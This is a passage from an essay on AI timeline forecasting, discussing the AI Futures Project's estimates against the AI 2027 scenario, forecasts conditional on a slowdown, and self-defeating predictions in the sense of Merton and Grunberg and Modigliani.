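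The new measures also lack an agreed level at which everyone should act. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it, based on her reading of METR's report and the policy. A warning is much less useful if people have to interpret it before deciding whether to act.

In the commentary *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 一色 (2026), the editor of a Japanese technology site, recalls thinking at first that people were making too much of ChatGPT, and realising soon afterwards that it had changed everything. He expects AGI to arrive in the same way, as a product that its makers regard as an ordinary improvement, so he doubts that a simulation can predict the month.

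Forecasters can also disagree about how closely events are following a detailed prediction. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. According to a discussion on Second Thoughts, that figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, and AI's effect on the speed of research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. By November, the AI Futures Project thought this effect was five months ahead of the scenario.

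### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues' November forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose. Most readers probably want a forecast that allows for a slowdown, which requires estimating how likely one is. Suppose AI that can do all white-collar work has a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown and a 10 percent chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 40 percent, the overall chance is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10, or 34 percent.

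Asking forecasters for both numbers is a simple way to find out which view they hold. Under a pure event view, a slowdown makes no difference, so the two numbers are equal. The more control a forecaster thinks people have, the further apart the numbers are. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include the chance of regulation in their estimate, so their number isn't directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's.

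A conditional forecast is also harder to prove wrong. OpenAI shelved a model in 2026 and Anthropic delayed training another. If expert-level AI doesn't arrive by 2028, people could argue about whether those decisions amounted to a substantial slowdown. The forecasters could prevent this by defining a substantial slowdown beforehand, for example as a certain number of months without a new frontier model.

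The group's forecast assumes that nobody slows AI development, but the group wants the forecast to bring about a slowdown. It calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments listened and AI arrived in 2035, anyone who remembered only the predicted date would think the warning had been mistaken. The sociologist Robert Merton described such self-defeating predictions in 1936. He gave the example of Marx's prediction that workers would become poorer, which helped inspire the trade unions that raised their wages.

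A forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction to her own forecast, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Suppose AI would arrive in two years if nobody reacted, but governments would respond to a published forecast of x years by delaying it (6 − x)/2 years. A forecast of two years would cause a delay of two years, so AI would arrive in four. But a forecast of three years and four months would cause a delay of one year and four months, and so would come true.

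This works only if the reaction changes gradually with the forecast. Suppose transformative AI would arrive in two years without a pause, and governments impose a three-year pause only if the published date is less than three years away. No forecast can then be right, because AI would arrive in five years if the forecast were under three years, and in two years otherwise.

Forecasters can still let others judge them by making predictions that come due before anyone has time to respond. The AI Futures Project made one when it gave an event a less than 4 percent chance. The event happened within three months. Progress had been faster than the model predicted, so a slowdown could not explain the mistake.
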